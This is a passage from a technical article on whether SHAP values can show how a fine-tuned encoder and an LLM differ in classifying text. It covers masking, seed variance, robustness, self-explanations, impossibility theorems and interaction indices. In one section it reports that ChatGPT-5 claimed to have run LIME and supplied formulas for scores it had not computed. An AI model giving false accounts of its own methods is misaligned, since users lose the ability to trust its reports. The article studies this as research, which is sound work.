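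One of two possible remedies, from Sridhar and colleagues, is to adjust the label scores with a linear formula, fitted so that masked inputs get the same label as the full inputs. By their measure, this improved LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans, but they show no such test for text. The adjustment also requires a score for every label, which many hosted LLMs don't provide.

Hase and colleagues instead add masked copies of the training texts during fine-tuning, keeping the original labels and between 5% and 50% of the words. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models handled masked texts much better. The company could do this with its encoder but not with a hosted LLM. SHAP would then explain the retrained encoder, so the explanation would be relevant only if the company deployed that version.

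Attributions can also show patterns when masking is not the main problem. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) created 20-token sequences, such as commas and full stops in random order, and labelled them at random. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on these sequences with ten random seeds each. For every test sequence, they recorded the top token from each of six attribution methods, including the Partition explainer.

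The top tokens were spread unevenly over positions and token types, even though there was nothing to learn that would favour any of them. The pattern depended on the combination of method, model and seed. BERT's position bias was mostly towards the end of the text.

A network trained on random labels may still depend on some position by accident, so some of these attributions could be accurate. But the methods gave different patterns for the same trained models, which suggests that part of each pattern came from the method. This is another reason to be careful with the finding by Roccabruna and colleagues that Llama's top tokens were mostly near the end.

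Unnatural text can't explain every difference between trained and prompted models, because feature rankings also differed in the credit-risk studies, where the masked inputs were complete records.

### How much models of one kind differ

Knowing how much attributions differ between two encoders helps in judging whether a difference between an encoder and an LLM comes from the type of model. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder, 100 times on the same 8,000 press articles to distinguish news from opinion. They varied only the random seed, which changed the order of the articles during training. All 100 models gave the same label on eight of ten test excerpts.

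Bogaert and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network from the output to the tokens. LRP masks no words and always gives the same result for the same model and text, so neither unnatural fragments nor sampling error can explain the variation they found.

They correlated each model's attributions with the average of the other models' attributions. The mean correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most news excerpts and between 0.4 and 0.5 for most opinion excerpts. Two individual models agree less than this, because averaging removes much of the variation. If all pairs of models are about equally similar, a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with the average implies only about 0.17 to 0.26 between two models.

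The result shows that one encoder's attributions can depend heavily on its training run. The attributions aren't necessarily wrong, because encoders from different runs may really rely on different words. If the company retrained its encoder on the same messages with a new seed, "refund" might no longer rank first, and the disagreement with the LLM might disappear.

People also vary in which words they choose, so their choices are a less definite standard for comparison with SHAP values than they might seem. Bogaert and colleagues asked 42 French speakers to highlight the words that had led them to their label. The annotators agreed more than the models did on the most important words, but less when the comparison included all words. They were more consistent on opinion texts, whereas the models were more consistent on news. The texts were also easy, since the study used only excerpts that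 all 26 first-round annotators had given the same label.

*Explaining News Bias Detection* compares two RoBERTa-type encoders, both fine-tuned to recognise biased sentences in news. The words with the largest SHAP values came from similar categories, mostly evaluative and emotional language such as "dubious", but the sizes of the values differed. One model had larger average values on neutral sentences it wrongly labelled as biased than on biased sentences it labelled correctly. The other showed the opposite pattern. The first model also wrongly flagged more of the neutral sentences, 15.6% against 5.7% for the second.

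The paper concludes that the models respond to similar words but use them differently. That may be true, but part of the difference in the size of the SHAP values could come from confidence alone, because the values were in probabilities and the first model was more confident in its false alarms (0.80 on average, against 0.67 for the second). The comparison of false alarms also covers only 37 sentences for one model and 12 for the other. The second model was also less inclined to label sentences as biased, since it missed 30% of the biased sentences while the first missed 20%.

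### A direct comparison of encoders and LLMs

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two encoders with four LLMs, using leave-one-out attribution rather than SHAP for all six. This method measures a word's importance as the fall in the predicted label's probability when that word alone is missing.

They took 200 texts from each of three datasets and edited each text in 18 ways, using six kinds of edit at three strengths. They swapped or deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted or shuffled words, and translated texts into German and back. This made 64,800 cases across six models, and in each one they checked whether the edit had changed which word was most important.

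| Edit | Top word changed, encoders | Top word changed, LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Shuffling words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |
| All edits | 47.0% | 12.5% |

If an encoder's top word changes about half the time after edits like these, its top word on a single message is weak evidence of what the encoder generally relies on. One typo in the refund message might change its top word.

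Zhang and colleagues ran several controls. Counting only cases where the edit left the label unchanged hardly affected the encoders' rates, which were 47.1% for BERT and 46.5% for RoBERTa. The LLMs' rates ranged from 7.5% to 13.3%. The average overlap between the five most important words before and after the edit was 0.85 to 0.89 in the LLMs and 0.60 to 0.62 in the encoders. On a subset of 180 BERT cases, the top word changed in 74.4% of cases with LIME and 58.9% with leave-one-out.

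None of this shows that the LLMs' architecture is responsible for their greater stability. The encoders have 110 and 125 million parameters, while the smallest LLM has 7 billion. Stability also improved with size among the LLMs, with instability rates of about 15% at 7 to 8 billion parameters and 8% at 70 billion. Zhang and colleagues called the advantage architectural in April, but acknowledged in their July version that the comparison doesn't separate architecture from size.

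Tie-breaking could also lower the LLMs' rate, because the leftmost of several equally important words counts as the top word. Suppose an LLM gives "complaint" a probability so close to 1 that removing any single word makes no recorded difference. Every word then has an importance of zero, so the first word counts as the top word. The same happens after the edit, so the explanation looks stable although it contains no information.

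This is an inference from the method, not a finding by Zhang and colleagues, but their controls don't exclude it. An LLM that is nearly certain will usually keep its label, so those cases remain in the analysis of unchanged labels. If the ties extend to the top five, the five leftmost words would also produce a high overlap. Counting the ties would show whether this matters.

Near-certainty could also have raised the encoders' rate. BERT and RoBERTa kept their labels in more than 99% of cases, so they may have been very confident as well. If the program recorded their probabilities more precisely, ties would be rare, but differences of 0.0001 or less might decide which word ranked first. Repeating the analysis in log-odds would reduce both problems.

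It is also unclear whether the code identifies the top word by its position, as the published formula does. If so, deleting any earlier word would count as a change even when the same word is still the top word. That would penalise every model except one whose top word is usually the first. The encoders did worst on deletion and shuffling, the two edits that change word positions.

### SHAP values and self-explanations

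When an LLM provides no log-probabilities, a team might ask it which words mattered and compare its answer with the encoder's SHAP values. Singh, Caragea and Li (2023) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion*. Annotators marked the triggers, the words describing what caused the emotion, in 900 social-media posts. Singh and colleagues computed SHAP values for EmoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, and asked GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca to name the emotions and the words most important for detecting them.

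GPT-4's words matched the triggers with an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68, depending on the dataset, while EmoBERTa's SHAP values scored 0.18 to 0.21. This looks like strong evidence that GPT-4 uses information about the situation and the encoder doesn't.

However, the examples in the LLMs' prompt presented the annotated triggers as the important words. GPT-4 could therefore score well by learning what kind of word to list, regardless of what had determined its label. When Singh and colleagues gave it the correct emotion and asked directly for the triggers, its scores were only 0.03 to 0.04 higher. GPT-4 may have been doing almost the same task both times, finding the cause of an emotion in a text.

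The test for whether EmoBERTa's words exactly matched a trigger counted only words with SHAP values above 0.85. If those values were in probability units, a text could rarely contain more than one such word, so a trigger of several words could rarely be matched. EmoBERTa was also much worse at the task, with F1 scores of 0.34 to 0.48 against 0.91 to 0.92 for GPT-4, so many of its SHAP values explained wrong labels.

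EmoBERTa and GPT-4 look similar when compared with automatically extracted key phrases instead of the triggers. The correlation with these phrases was 0.82 to 0.96 for EmoBERTa's SHAP values and 0.86 to 0.95 for GPT-4's stated words. Llama 2 and Alpaca, which are also LLMs, scored only 0.23 to 0.28 on the triggers, much closer to EmoBERTa's score than to GPT-4's.

Self-explanations have also done poorly in tests of newer models. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. Each LLM also scored the importance of every field or word in the same call. Each prompt was either a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or a request with ten worked examples.

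The importance rankings depended on the form of the prompt. For Claude and Llama, Kendall's τ between the rankings from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5, it averaged about 0.6. When the prompt asked about words instead of fields, averaging the word scores within each field often gave a ranking almost unrelated to the LLM's own ranking of the fields.

Teofili and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring features first and measuring how quickly the F1 score fell. On this measure, where lower is better, self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while CERTA and LEMON, two methods that change the input and observe the output, stayed below 0.1. Neither method is SHAP, although LEMON is based on LIME. The test probably favours them somewhat because it also changes the input. But it measures the same kind of effect that SHAP values describe, and self-explanations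 were clearly worse at predicting that effect.

In another test, which did not involve removing features, the LLMs had to propose changes to the records that would reverse their answer. When Teofili and colleagues applied changes to whole fields, the answer reversed in 63% to 81% of cases. The LLMs could therefore predict their own behaviour to some extent, but they were often wrong.

They also asked each model how it had arrived at its scores. Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave formulas, but in some answers it called the values "illustrative placeholders". Llama named a different method from one record to the next. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm, so a score of 0.8 from an LLM doesn't mean the same thing as a SHAP value of 0.8.

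Treating agreement as confirmation would be equally risky. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared the explanations of the LLM DeepSeek-R1 with the most influential words in simple linear classifiers. When the LLM's label was correct, its explanations mentioned more of the words that supported the label. Patil notes that this overlap doesn't measure faithfulness to the LLM. On news topics, the LLM's accuracy was 84.8% after removing the supporting words and 85.4% after removing random words. The LLM could evidently classify the texts accurately without most of the words that mattered most to the linear classifier. An LLM whose explanation cites "refund" as important may likewise give the same label without that word.

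Self-explanations can still save time. Teofili and colleagues used them to choose which features to test, then measured the effects of only those features. Their method was nearly as faithful as a full search and used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. The company could similarly use the LLM's stated reasons as suggestions for how to group a long message into phrases before computing SHAP values.

### Settings to match

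A fair comparison gives both models the same task and the same masked texts, and measures their outputs in the same way.

| Setting | What to do |
|---|---|
| Messages | Use messages that get the same label from both models, and record how confident each model is |
| Players | Use the same whole words or phrases, not each model's own tokens |
| Masking | Create each masked message once and send exactly the same text to both |
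| Label score | Use the log-odds of the same label against the same alternatives |
| Empty message | Record both scores, since the SHAP values start from them |
| Estimation | Use the same method, number of calls and random orders or tree |
| Prompt | Keep the instruction fixed, and either turn reasoning off or generate it anew for each masked message |
| Comparison | Compare shares of the total absolute SHAP value, and choose the measure of agreement in advance |

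Using the same random orders for both models can make the estimated difference between their attributions more accurate. If an unusual order inflates the value of "refund" in both, subtracting one value from the other cancels much of the error.

Some differences remain even when both models receive identical inputs. Without a mask token that both models recognise, the company has to delete words or replace them with others, and either method can suit one model better than the other. The company should repeat the calculation with a second kind of masking to see whether the disagreement remains.

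The comparison also needs a baseline for how much attributions vary within each model. Researchers could retrain the encoder with five seeds, reword the LLM's instruction five times, and compute SHAP values for each version. Suppose the correlation is typically 0.5 between two encoders and 0.7 between two prompts. A correlation of 0.45 between the encoder and the LLM would then be unremarkable, while a correlation of 0.05 would need another explanation. If "refund" has the highest attribution in nearly all the encoders and "nobody has answered" has the highest under nearly all the prompts, with both kinds of masking, the measurement is unlikely to be the only cause of the difference.

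## The case that attributions alone cannot show what a model relies on

Suppose the company has ruled out measurement as the cause of the disagreement, because its SHAP values are exact, every setting matches, and it remains after retraining the encoder and rewording the LLM's prompt. The values then correctly describe how each model scores the masked versions of the message.

Whether a model relies on "refund" depends on what happens when someone realistically changes that word and leaves the rest of the text alone. A SHAP value instead averages the word's effects over thousands of fragments of the text. Critics have proved that this average can be a poor guide to the effect of a realistic change, even when the calculation is correct.

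### A deciding word with a SHAP value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva began this line of criticism with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). A later paper by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, has an example with only two features, which is easy to turn into text. Suppose a classifier receives two-word messages and gives the label "delivery problem" these log-odds:

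| Message | Log-odds of "delivery problem" |
|---|---|
| refund late | −1 |
| refund early | −1 |
| order late | +1 |
| order early | −7 |

The classifier scores "refund late" at −1. Changing "late" to "early" or any other word leaves the score unchanged, but changing "refund" to "order" raises it to +1 and changes the label. For this message, the classifier therefore relies on "refund" and not on "late".

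To calculate the SHAP values, the program fills in a missing word with each of its two options and averages the scores. This gives −2 for the empty text, −1 for "refund" alone, 0 for "late" alone and −1 for the full text.

| Order of adding | Effect of "refund" | Effect of "late" |
|---|---|---|
| "refund", then "late" | −1 − (−2) = +1 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| "late", then "refund" | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − (−2) = +2 |
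| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | +1 |

SHAP gives all the credit to "late", which makes no difference when "refund" is present, and none to "refund", the deciding word. The null player condition doesn't prevent this, because it gives zero only to words that never change the score of any coalition, and "late" changes the score when "refund" is missing.

The exact zero for "refund" is a coincidence. If "order early" scored −3 instead of −7, "refund" would get −0.5 and "late" +0.5. But "late", though irrelevant, gets a positive value whenever "order late" scores higher than "order early".

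The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose the encoder gives "order early" −7, the LLM gives it −3, and they agree on the other three messages. Changing either word in "refund late" on its own then has the same effect on both models, yet their SHAP values differ. The difference comes entirely from "order early", which shares no words with the message the company wants to explain.

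### How often this happens

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. For "refund late", the only such set is "refund" alone. They checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one for at least one input.

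That figure overstates how common the problem is, because a function counts as failing if any one of its 16 inputs does. Counted by input, the rate is about 10%, and an irrelevant feature has the largest value in only about 0.2% of cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such failures exist for functions with any number of features, but does not establish how common they are.

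Most of the 65,534 functions are arbitrary ones that nobody would train a model to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, therefore examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease from symptoms and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 151 of 768 possible inputs for the first tree and 82 of 486 for the second. In five models they built from public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

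These models are more realistic, but they are tiny compared with BERT. The calculations also treat every combination of feature values as equally likely, even combinations of symptoms that rarely occur together. The failure rate for text classifiers is unknown. However, Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous and differentiable functions with the same fault, so smoothness does not prevent it.

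### No better than random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result that covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

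The theorem also requires continuous numerical features and a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and follow a different, piecewise linear function further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

A single feature can illustrate the idea of the proof. In an invented example, three models estimate the probability of "complaint" from the number of days a customer has waited, with all values from 0 to 10 equally likely. The customer here has waited 8 days. Because there is only one feature, its SHAP value must, by efficiency, equal the model's score for this customer minus the model's average score.

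| Model | Probability of "complaint" | Score at 8 days | Average score | SHAP value | Effect of a slightly longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Raises the score |
| B | Rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 at 7.5 days, then stays there | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | None |
| C | Rises steadily from 0 to 1 at 7.5 days, then falls to 0 at 10 days | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Lowers the score |

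Nobody could tell from the value of 0.3 which of these models the company is using. Two models can also score a range of inputs identically but have different SHAP values there. Suppose model D gives 0.7 for any wait of up to 7 days and the same scores as A after that. A and D treat all waits between 7 and 10 days identically, but D's average score is 0.745, so its SHAP value is only 0.055.

The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any SHAP value, one can adjust the model's outputs far from the input until the average score produces that value.

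"No better than random guessing" describes worst-case performance here. Suppose an analyst uses the SHAP value to decide whether a longer wait raises or lowers the score. The analyst's rule has two worst-case success rates, one for models where a longer wait raises the score and one for models where it lowers it. Tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%, and always answering "raises" gives 100% and 0%. Under the theorem, no rule based on the SHAP value can guarantee two rates that add up to more than 100%. Because the theorem only limits guarantees, a rule could still work well on the models people train.

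Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They checked whether attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, though none did well on images. The test suited the simpler methods because it changed a feature by at most 10% of its range, while SHAP compares the input with the whole dataset.

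Words have no such small steps, and the theorem in this form doesn't cover features that are only present or absent, but a simpler argument applies to text. If the company uses mask tokens, the exact SHAP values for the refund message depend on 4,096 versions of it, none of which contains "brochure". Two encoders could give the same scores to all 4,096 versions, and so have identical SHAP values, but respond differently when someone changes "refund" to "brochure". Only tests with real words can show whether real encoders differ in this way.

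### Causes and contrasts

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that SHAP doesn't suit the questions people usually want an explanation to answer.

Many questions about what a model relies on are causal, such as what would happen to the score if a word were different. SHAP values depend on how the program fills in missing words. Suppose half of all messages contain both "refund" and "money", and the other half contain neither. The encoder gives a score of 1 if "refund" is present and 0 if it isn't, and ignores "money".

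One option is to fill in the words that normally accompany the rest of the text. Knowing that a message contains "money" then raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, because "refund" must be there too. Each word gets a SHAP value of 0.25, although deleting "money" would not change the encoder's score. If the LLM uses only "money", it gets the same SHAP values. Comparing the values would not show that the models rely on different words.

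The other option is to fill in each missing word independently of the rest. This gives the encoder 0.5 for "refund" and 0 for "money", and gives the LLM 0 for "refund" and 0.5 for "money", which is what the company wants to know. But the program now has to score messages that contain only one of the two words, and neither model has seen such messages in the company's data. Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the two options as a catch-22.

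People also tend to ask contrastive questions, such as why a message got the label "complaint" rather than "enquiry". SHAP explains the difference between the message's score and the score of an empty or average text, which may not resemble anything the company would expect to receive. The encoder and the LLM can also score that text differently, so the attributions may explain a different contrast for each model.

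Kumar and colleagues illustrate another difficulty using the example of a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. People would normally cite the temperature to explain the long wings, since neither mutation is necessary if the other is present. The "still no refund" example has the same structure, because the LLM needs "refund" and either "still" or "no". "Still" and "no" each got a Shapley value of 1/6.

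Removing "still" alone doesn't change the answer, so 1/6 overstates the effect of removing it. But giving zero to both "still" and "no" would hide that the LLM's answer depends on at least one of them being present. A single number per word can't show both the effect of removing each word alone and the effect of removing both.

### What the analyst has to know already

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds to knowing the model's output. They start with all the models that could have produced that output, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models form a simpler class, meaning one whose members are less able to fit random labels.

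SHAP explanations are not informative in this sense if the analyst knows only that the model is a decision tree, but they become informative once the analyst also knows that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues expect the same of deep neural networks, although their proof for SHAP concerns trees. The company has no comparable guarantee that its encoder or LLM is simple.

Their standard is strict, because SHAP values do rule out every model that would have produced different values. If the exact values for two models differ under matching settings, the company knows that the models differ somewhere, but not whether they differ on messages that customers write or only on fragments.

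Another theorem concerns features that carry nearly the same information, such as the words "refund" and "reimbursed". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful and stable. Suppose one encoder relies more on "refund" and an equally accurate one relies more on "reimbursed". A faithful ranking has to change from one encoder to the other, so it can't be stable. The company can still have a faithful ranking for a particular encoder, but it should expect some disagreement with the LLM's ranking even if both models have learned the same thing about refunds.

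### Replies to the critics

One reply comes from the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), who in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* blame the value function rather than the Shapley value. They propose a value function that is 1 if the words in the coalition guarantee the model's output and 0 if they don't. In "refund late", this gives "refund" a value of 1 and "late" a value of 0. They prove that irrelevant features then always get an attribution of zero and relevant ones never do. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also blames the value function.

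This would be hard to use for real messages. Checking a guarantee means considering every possible replacement for the missing words, and some replacement will probably change the label unless nearly all the original words are kept. If only the full refund message guarantees "complaint", each of its 12 words gets 1/12, and the company learns nothing from the scores.

A version in the same paper that needs less computation uses the share of replacements that leave the output unchanged. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the new version did so for none. But those trees had more than two possible outputs. For a classifier that chooses between "complaint" and "other", the new version amounts to using a label score of 1 or 0, and Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that the values can still be misleading for such classifiers.

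Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, defends Shapley values for LLMs on practical grounds in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. Molnar argues that the method needs only inputs and outputs, and that attempts to explain LLMs through their internal workings have done little for users so far. Molnar also recommends choosing replacements to suit the question, such as swapping one place name for another, and notes that the choice of replacement changes what the values mean.

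Well-chosen replacements partly answer the objection about contrasts, because the company can decide what to compare "refund" with. They still don't solve the problem of irrelevant words. If the program always replaces "refund" with "order" and "late" with "early", the SHAP values for "refund late" are +2 for "refund" and +4 for "late". Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their first experiments, fixed replacements of this kind caused even more failures than averaging did.

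Another fair objection is that the proofs rely on functions built to make attributions fail. A trained text classifier may well behave similarly on a masked message and on a realistic rewrite of it, and its SHAP values would then be a reasonable guide to what it relies on. Wang and colleagues' hate-speech results give this some support, but only for comparing texts within one model, and the company wants to compare two.

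The most modest defence of SHAP values is that they suggest what to investigate. Kumar and colleagues accept that the values might help in this way, but also cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. For the company, the values are a reason to test "refund" and "nobody has answered" before other words. Words with low values also need some checks, because "refund" had a value of zero in the example where it decided the label.

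Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. For ten numerical features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The company's question about two phrases is much narrower, so answering it should take far fewer runs.

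## Whether word scores can separate keywords from context

One SHAP value per word isn't enough to conclude, as the company would like to, that its encoder reacts to a keyword while its LLM takes the context into account. This is true even if the values are exact and the masking suits both models.

The classifier in the "not good" example had learned that "not" reverses "good". Suppose another classifier treats each word independently. It starts at 0.5, adds 0.05 if "good" is present and subtracts 0.45 if "not" is present.

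| | Combining classifier | Adding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the empty text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for "good" | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Score for "not" | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Score for "not good" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value of "good" | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Both classifiers give "not good" the same label, probability and attributions. But the adding classifier has only learned that "not" is a negative word, and it gives "good" a barely higher probability of being positive than an empty text.

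The SHAP values match because Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition's score and the score of the words it leaves out (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*). The coalition "good" leaves out "not", and the difference is 0.5 in both classifiers (0.9 − 0.4 and 0.55 − 0.05). Adding the same amount to both scores in such a pair changes no Shapley value. The refund message has 2,048 of these pairs, so a huge number of different classifiers would give it the same SHAP values.

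In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) give a similar example with the formulas *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃. When every feature equals 1, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1 under both formulas. They propose also reporting a residual, which measures how far a feature's effects depart from simple addition. The residual is 0.35 for both words in the combining classifier and 0 for both in the adding one. A large residual indicates that a word interacts with other features but doesn't identify them.

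### What a high score leaves open

If the LLM's largest SHAP values fall on "nobody has answered", the phrase may have the same effect in every message, or its effect may depend on "refund". If the effect is always the same, the LLM would also lean towards "complaint" for "I rang my neighbour's bell and nobody has answered, so please bring the parcel tomorrow". High scores on the words around "refund" show that those words influence the classification, but not that they change the effect of "refund".

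A high score on a keyword is just as ambiguous. In the earlier "still no refund" example, the LLM answered "complaint" only if the text contained "refund" and at least one of the other words. "Refund" got 2/3 of the credit, although it never produced the label on its own. A classifier that added 2/3 for "refund" and 1/6 for each of the other words would have the same SHAP values, but it would give "refund" the same weight in a thank-you note.

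The sceptics are right about this part of the company's conclusion, and simple arithmetic is enough to show it without the impossibility theorems. SHAP values can show which words get the most credit, but not whether the model adds up their effects or uses the words in combination. That information can still be recovered from the coalition scores.

### Interaction indices

An interaction index gives a number to a set of words instead of a single word. For a pair, the Shapley interaction index is

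$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{(p-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the effect of word *i* when word *j* is present minus its effect when *j* is absent. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues call this the discrete derivative in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). The index averages this difference over all coalitions of the other words, and the same idea extends to three or more words.

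"Not good" has no other words, so the index equals the bracketed expression. For the combining classifier it is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.7, and for the adding classifier it is 0.1 − 0.55 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 0. The index distinguishes the two classifiers, which the SHAP values could not do.

In "still no refund", the index is +0.5 for "refund" with "still", +0.5 for "refund" with "no", and −0.5 for "still" with "no". The positive values mean that "refund" has an effect only alongside one of the other words. The negative value means that either of those words is enough, so the second adds little. But in "not good", a negative value meant that one word reversed the other. The sign alone doesn't distinguish redundancy from reversal, so it helps to check the four scores behind a large value.

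The choice of label score also affects this index, and log-odds are the safer choice for this comparison. In the earlier example of two models that both weigh "refund" and "nobody has answered" 4 to 1, neither phrase changes the other's effect on the log-odds, so the index is 0 for both models. On probabilities, the index is −0.22 for the encoder and −0.45 for the more confident LLM. Those interactions exist only because a probability can't exceed 1.

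A strong interaction between words doesn't always mean that a model is using context in the usual sense. A model that reacts only to the exact phrase "nobody has answered" has strong interactions among the phrase's three words, but it is still matching a phrase. Treating the phrase as a single player in the Shapley calculation removes these internal interactions and leaves the disputed interaction between the phrase and "refund".

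For a 12-word message, calculating the exact interactions for all 66 pairs needs no further model calls after exact SHAP values, because both use the same 4,096 coalitions. A quick check of one pair takes four calls: the full message, the message without "refund", the message without "nobody has answered", and the message without both. This check measures the interaction only when all the other words are present, which is the part of the average closest to a real message.

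In a preliminary look at a few sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and Shapley interaction values, so attention weights do not appear to be a reliable substitute for computing those values.

### How SPEX finds interactions in long texts

A 100-word message has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 triples and far too many coalitions to score them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking every combination by assuming that only a few interactions have a noticeable effect (sparsity) and that each involves only a few words, usually fewer than five.

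SPEX writes the label score as a sum of coefficients, one for each possible set of words. A coefficient changes sign if the masked text contains an odd number of the words in its set. The coefficients for "not good" are as follows.

| Set of words | Combining classifier | Adding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.300 |
| good | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| not | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| good, not | −0.175 | 0 |

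For the text "good", the coefficients for the two sets that contain that word change sign, and the combining classifier's score is 0.475 + 0.025 + 0.225 + 0.175 = 0.9. The two classifiers have the same coefficients for single words but differ in the coefficient for the pair, which is a quarter of the interaction index, and in the coefficient for the empty set, which is the average score.

To find the large coefficients without calculating all of them, SPEX proceeds in four steps.

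1. It creates eight random groups of words, with each word having a 50% chance of joining each group. There are 256 ways to select some of these groups. For each selection, SPEX keeps the words that belong to an odd number of the selected groups and masks the rest.
2. It converts the 256 scores into 256 totals, each of which adds up a different batch of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
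3. To identify the words behind it, SPEX repeats the 256 texts with a chosen set of words switched, so that masked words return and visible ones disappear. A coefficient changes sign if its set shares an odd number of words with the switched set. SPEX chooses the switched sets with an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing garbled transmissions. The pattern of signs then identifies the words even if smaller coefficients disturb some of the signs.
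4. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other totals that contain it. This can isolate further coefficients, and the process continues until no more turn up.

SPEX uses three random groupings. For a 100-word text, it scores 41 versions of each set of 256 texts, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 calls. With four groups instead of eight, it needs only 1,968 calls but can miss more interactions. For the refund message, the standard setting would require 21,504 masked texts, but only 4,096 different ones exist, so scoring them all is simpler.

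### How well it predicts masked texts

Kang and colleagues tested whether the resulting formula could predict a model's scores for 10,000 new masked versions of each text. They measured this with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The model was a fine-tuned DistilBERT that classified film reviews, and the label score was its output for "positive" before conversion to a probability.

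| Words in review | SPEX | All pairs | Banzhaf values | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | – | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | – | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |

The test is unfair to SHAP because it masks each word with a probability of one half. Banzhaf values come from a regression on texts masked this way, whereas Shapley values give more weight to texts with nearly all or nearly none of their words masked. It is better to compare SPEX with the Banzhaf values, because adding them up gives predictions close to the best that summed word scores can achieve.

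By that standard, adding up word scores fails to explain about a sixth of the variation in the shortest reviews and about a third in reviews of 32 to 63 words. Even a small fine-tuned encoder therefore combines words a good deal, which is evidence against the idea that these encoders only count keywords. Kang and colleagues masked words by replacing them with a token for unknown words, so some of these interactions may be reactions to the fragments this creates.

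For reviews of up to 63 words, a much simpler method came within 0.04 of SPEX. This method, shown in the "All pairs" column, is a regression that assigns a separate score to every word and every pair of words. A company with short messages may therefore not need SPEX.

SPEX also assumes that the interactions are sparse, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail if they aren't. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX found about 114 coefficients on average, fewer than one per word. In the shortest reviews, it found about 370, which was 37% of all possible sets.

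### ProxySPEX

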